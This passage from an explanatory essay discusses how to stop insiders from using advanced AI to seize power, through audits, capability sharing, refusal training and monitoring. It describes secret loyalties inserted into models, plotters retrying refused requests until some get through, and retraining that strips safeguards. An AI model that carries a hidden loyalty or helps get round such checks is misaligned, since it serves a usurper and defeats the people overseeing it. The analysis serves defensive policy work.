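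Audits also have to be unannounced. At Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, the security contractor received up to three weeks' notice of which buildings mock attackers would target. According to Bunn and Sagan, the contractor put its best guards on duty, some guards disabled the sensors that recorded hits on them, and the force earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. An AI company that knew which model the auditors would examine could show them a clean one.

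Banerjee and Aarne think no single check is likely to be enough. They recommend protecting the computers, auditing the data, auditing the model, and then monitoring the system in use in case the first three have failed. They consider all four methods badly underdeveloped and think companies have too little commercial incentive to improve them. They want American intelligence agencies to test AI companies' defences by trying to break in.

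### Sharing the strongest capabilities

An insider with sole use of the best AI has an advantage over everyone who might resist. Forethought proposes reducing this advantage by sharing AI capabilities, on terms that depend on the capability. AI that is good at political strategy should generally be available to the public. Hacking abilities should go first to the people who defend important systems, and several government bodies should oversee AI for military research. Employees and auditors should have the AI used to build other AI, because without it they might not be able to recognise a sophisticated secret loyalty in an AI system.

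Sharing can make other dangers worse. A model that could help a senator's staff detect an illegal hacking campaign could also help a criminal start one. Forethought accepts this trade-off and recommends limiting the most dangerous capabilities to trusted recipients and monitoring their use closely. There need not be many recipients. If four independent bodies had the same model, a usurper would have to overcome or deceive all of them, and the risk of a leak would still be much lower than with public release.

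This is compatible with the earlier point about giving access to 20 people instead of 200, because using a model and changing it are different powers. A project can let many people use a model and inspect its records while letting very few alter its training. Restricting who can alter the training reduces the number of possible usurpers, but also restricting who can use or inspect the model would leave the remaining few with less to fear from their colleagues.

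A chief executive could stop sharing by keeping the next model inside the company. Contracts could make this harder, because a government that buys AI can insist on access to the supplier's best systems, and neither party can rewrite a contract alone. Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent projects, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggests giving autonomous weapons a human-controlled off switch that works without the AI's cooperation. A president could try to weaken all of these rules, so they would be safer in legislation than in the defence department's own policies.

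### AI systems that refuse

Obedient AI removes the need for human helpers who might refuse, so one response is to train the AI to refuse. In April 2025 Forethought recommended that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone evade a project's security or insert a secret loyalty. It specified that these rules should cover the systems that build other AI.

Anthropic has since adopted a rule of this kind. Its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI promised in its late 2025 Model Spec not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. That wording is broader, but because it is a promise by the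 company, it is less reassuring if the danger comes from the people who run the company.

Refusals are much more effective when somebody notices them. Suppose a plot needs ten tasks that the AI ought to refuse, and each request has a 20 per cent chance of getting through. With one try at each task, the plotter has about a one in ten million chance of completing all ten. With 20 tries at each, the chance is about 89 per cent. Logging refusals and suspending anyone who keeps repeating a forbidden request limits the number of tries, which keeps the plotter's chance closer to the first figure than the second.

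Anyone who can retrain the model can train it to stop refusing. Researchers also often change models for legitimate reasons, and any of these changes might weaken a safeguard. Forethought suggests keeping versions without safeguards behind a system that logs their use, requiring several people to approve access, or not creating such versions at all. It acknowledges that nobody yet has a robust solution to the danger from retraining. Refusal therefore protects much better against an employee who can only use the model than against a leader who can have it changed.

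It can also be hard to tell which side is seizing power. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers had orders from their lawful commander, and parliament voted to repeal the decree within hours. A military AI would have had to decide whom to obey in the meantime. If it always obeyed the president, it might have helped him seize power, and if it followed its own view of the constitution, it would have been exercising considerable power itself. A reasonable rule might be to refuse any use of force against a legislature or a court and leave other disputes to people. A clever usurper would look for a method the rule did not cover, but the rule would at least block the most direct one.

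### Opportunists and determined leaders

All of these measures have gaps, and a senior insider could weaken most of them. Forethought still thinks they could substantially reduce the risk, partly because many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who would not spend years creating a chance to seize power. If so, even obstacles that a determined person could remove might prevent most attempts.

The West German motorcycle thefts fit this view, since a thief needed only to bring a helmet and most apparently did not. The employees who began stealing only after years in a trusted job fit it too. But stealing a motorcycle and taking over a country attract different people. Forethought offers its claim as a possibility, and there is no direct evidence of how many potential usurpers are opportunists.

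How well obstacles work depends heavily on how many would-be usurpers are opportunists and how many are determined. Suppose obstacles stop 99 per cent of attempts by opportunists and half of those by determined people. If nine tenths of would-be usurpers are opportunists, the obstacles stop about 94 per cent of attempts. If only half are, they stop about 75 per cent. Even in the first case, determined people would make roughly 85 per cent of the successful attempts. Once a project has basic controls, further improvements should therefore focus on stopping the most determined people.

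Determined insiders adapt to security measures. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, worked in the part of the bureau that hunted spies. Bunn and Sagan describe how he searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone suspected him, and avoided job moves that would have required a lie detector test. They conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need the closest monitoring. Leaders can also create their own opportunities, as the former South Korean president did when he sent drones into North Korea to produce a pretext for martial law.

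Controls can still help against such a leader by making preparation visible. Suppose a project has five separate controls and its leader has an 80 per cent chance of removing each without provoking resistance. The leader then has a 33 per cent chance of removing all five without resistance. If the chance for each control is only 50 per cent, the chance of removing all five falls to 3 per cent. That could make success too unlikely for an attempt to be worthwhile, although even 3 per cent would be enough for someone who values control of the AI enormously.

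The chance that a control is quietly removed depends on who would object. Forethought points out that other powerful people have reason to resist when a leader ends transparency or shared decision-making, because they lose something by it. A leader will find it harder to justify scrapping a control that places little burden on the project. An automatic response would also help. For example, if monitoring stopped without the auditor's consent, the data centre's owner could be required to suspend the project's computing power until someone explained why.

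Such rules are easiest to introduce before anyone knows who will be in a position to seize power. Two rival executives might both accept an auditor with the right to stop a dangerous training run, because the auditor would protect each from the other. Once one executive has a clear lead, that person has much less reason to agree.

### What prevention costs

Prevention slows down honest work. If 200 researchers each make five changes a week, and each change needs half an hour of review, the reviews take 500 hours a week, or more than twelve people working full time. If AI systems make 100,000 such changes a week, human review would take about 1,250 people. The company would have to use AI reviewers for most changes and keep human reviewers for the riskiest, and the loyalty of the AI reviewers would then become a concern. A company that accepted the delay might also fall behind a less careful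 rival, which could be worse for everyone.

Some of the burden is unnecessary. Bunn and Sagan cite a security researcher's estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless, ineffective or harmful, and they recommend finding and abolishing such rules. People who have to follow senseless rules tend to ignore the sensible ones as well. A company could place very strict safeguards on the few actions that might lead to a seizure of control and leave most daily research alone.

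Monitoring also reduces staff's privacy and may make them resentful. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. This does not show that monitoring causes sabotage. Aggrieved staff are also less likely to report a colleague. A company could limit these harms by recording what people do to the models but not their private messages, and by monitoring executives at least as closely as junior engineers.

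The people who run the controls become powerful insiders. Guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in one database of guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. A head of security who could read every log, cancel anyone's access and approve exceptions would be well placed to seize control or help someone else do it. Handing the controls to a government would give officials the same power, and a president who wanted to stay in office could use a safety inspection to take over a company.

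Most of this power is less dangerous if it can only be used to stop things. Suppose an auditor can block a training run but cannot start one, change a model or use it. The auditor could still delay a project or demand favours from the people running it, so the company should be able to appeal quickly to a court or an independent panel. But the auditor could not use the veto to make the AI serve anyone, and a harmful delay can be put right afterwards.
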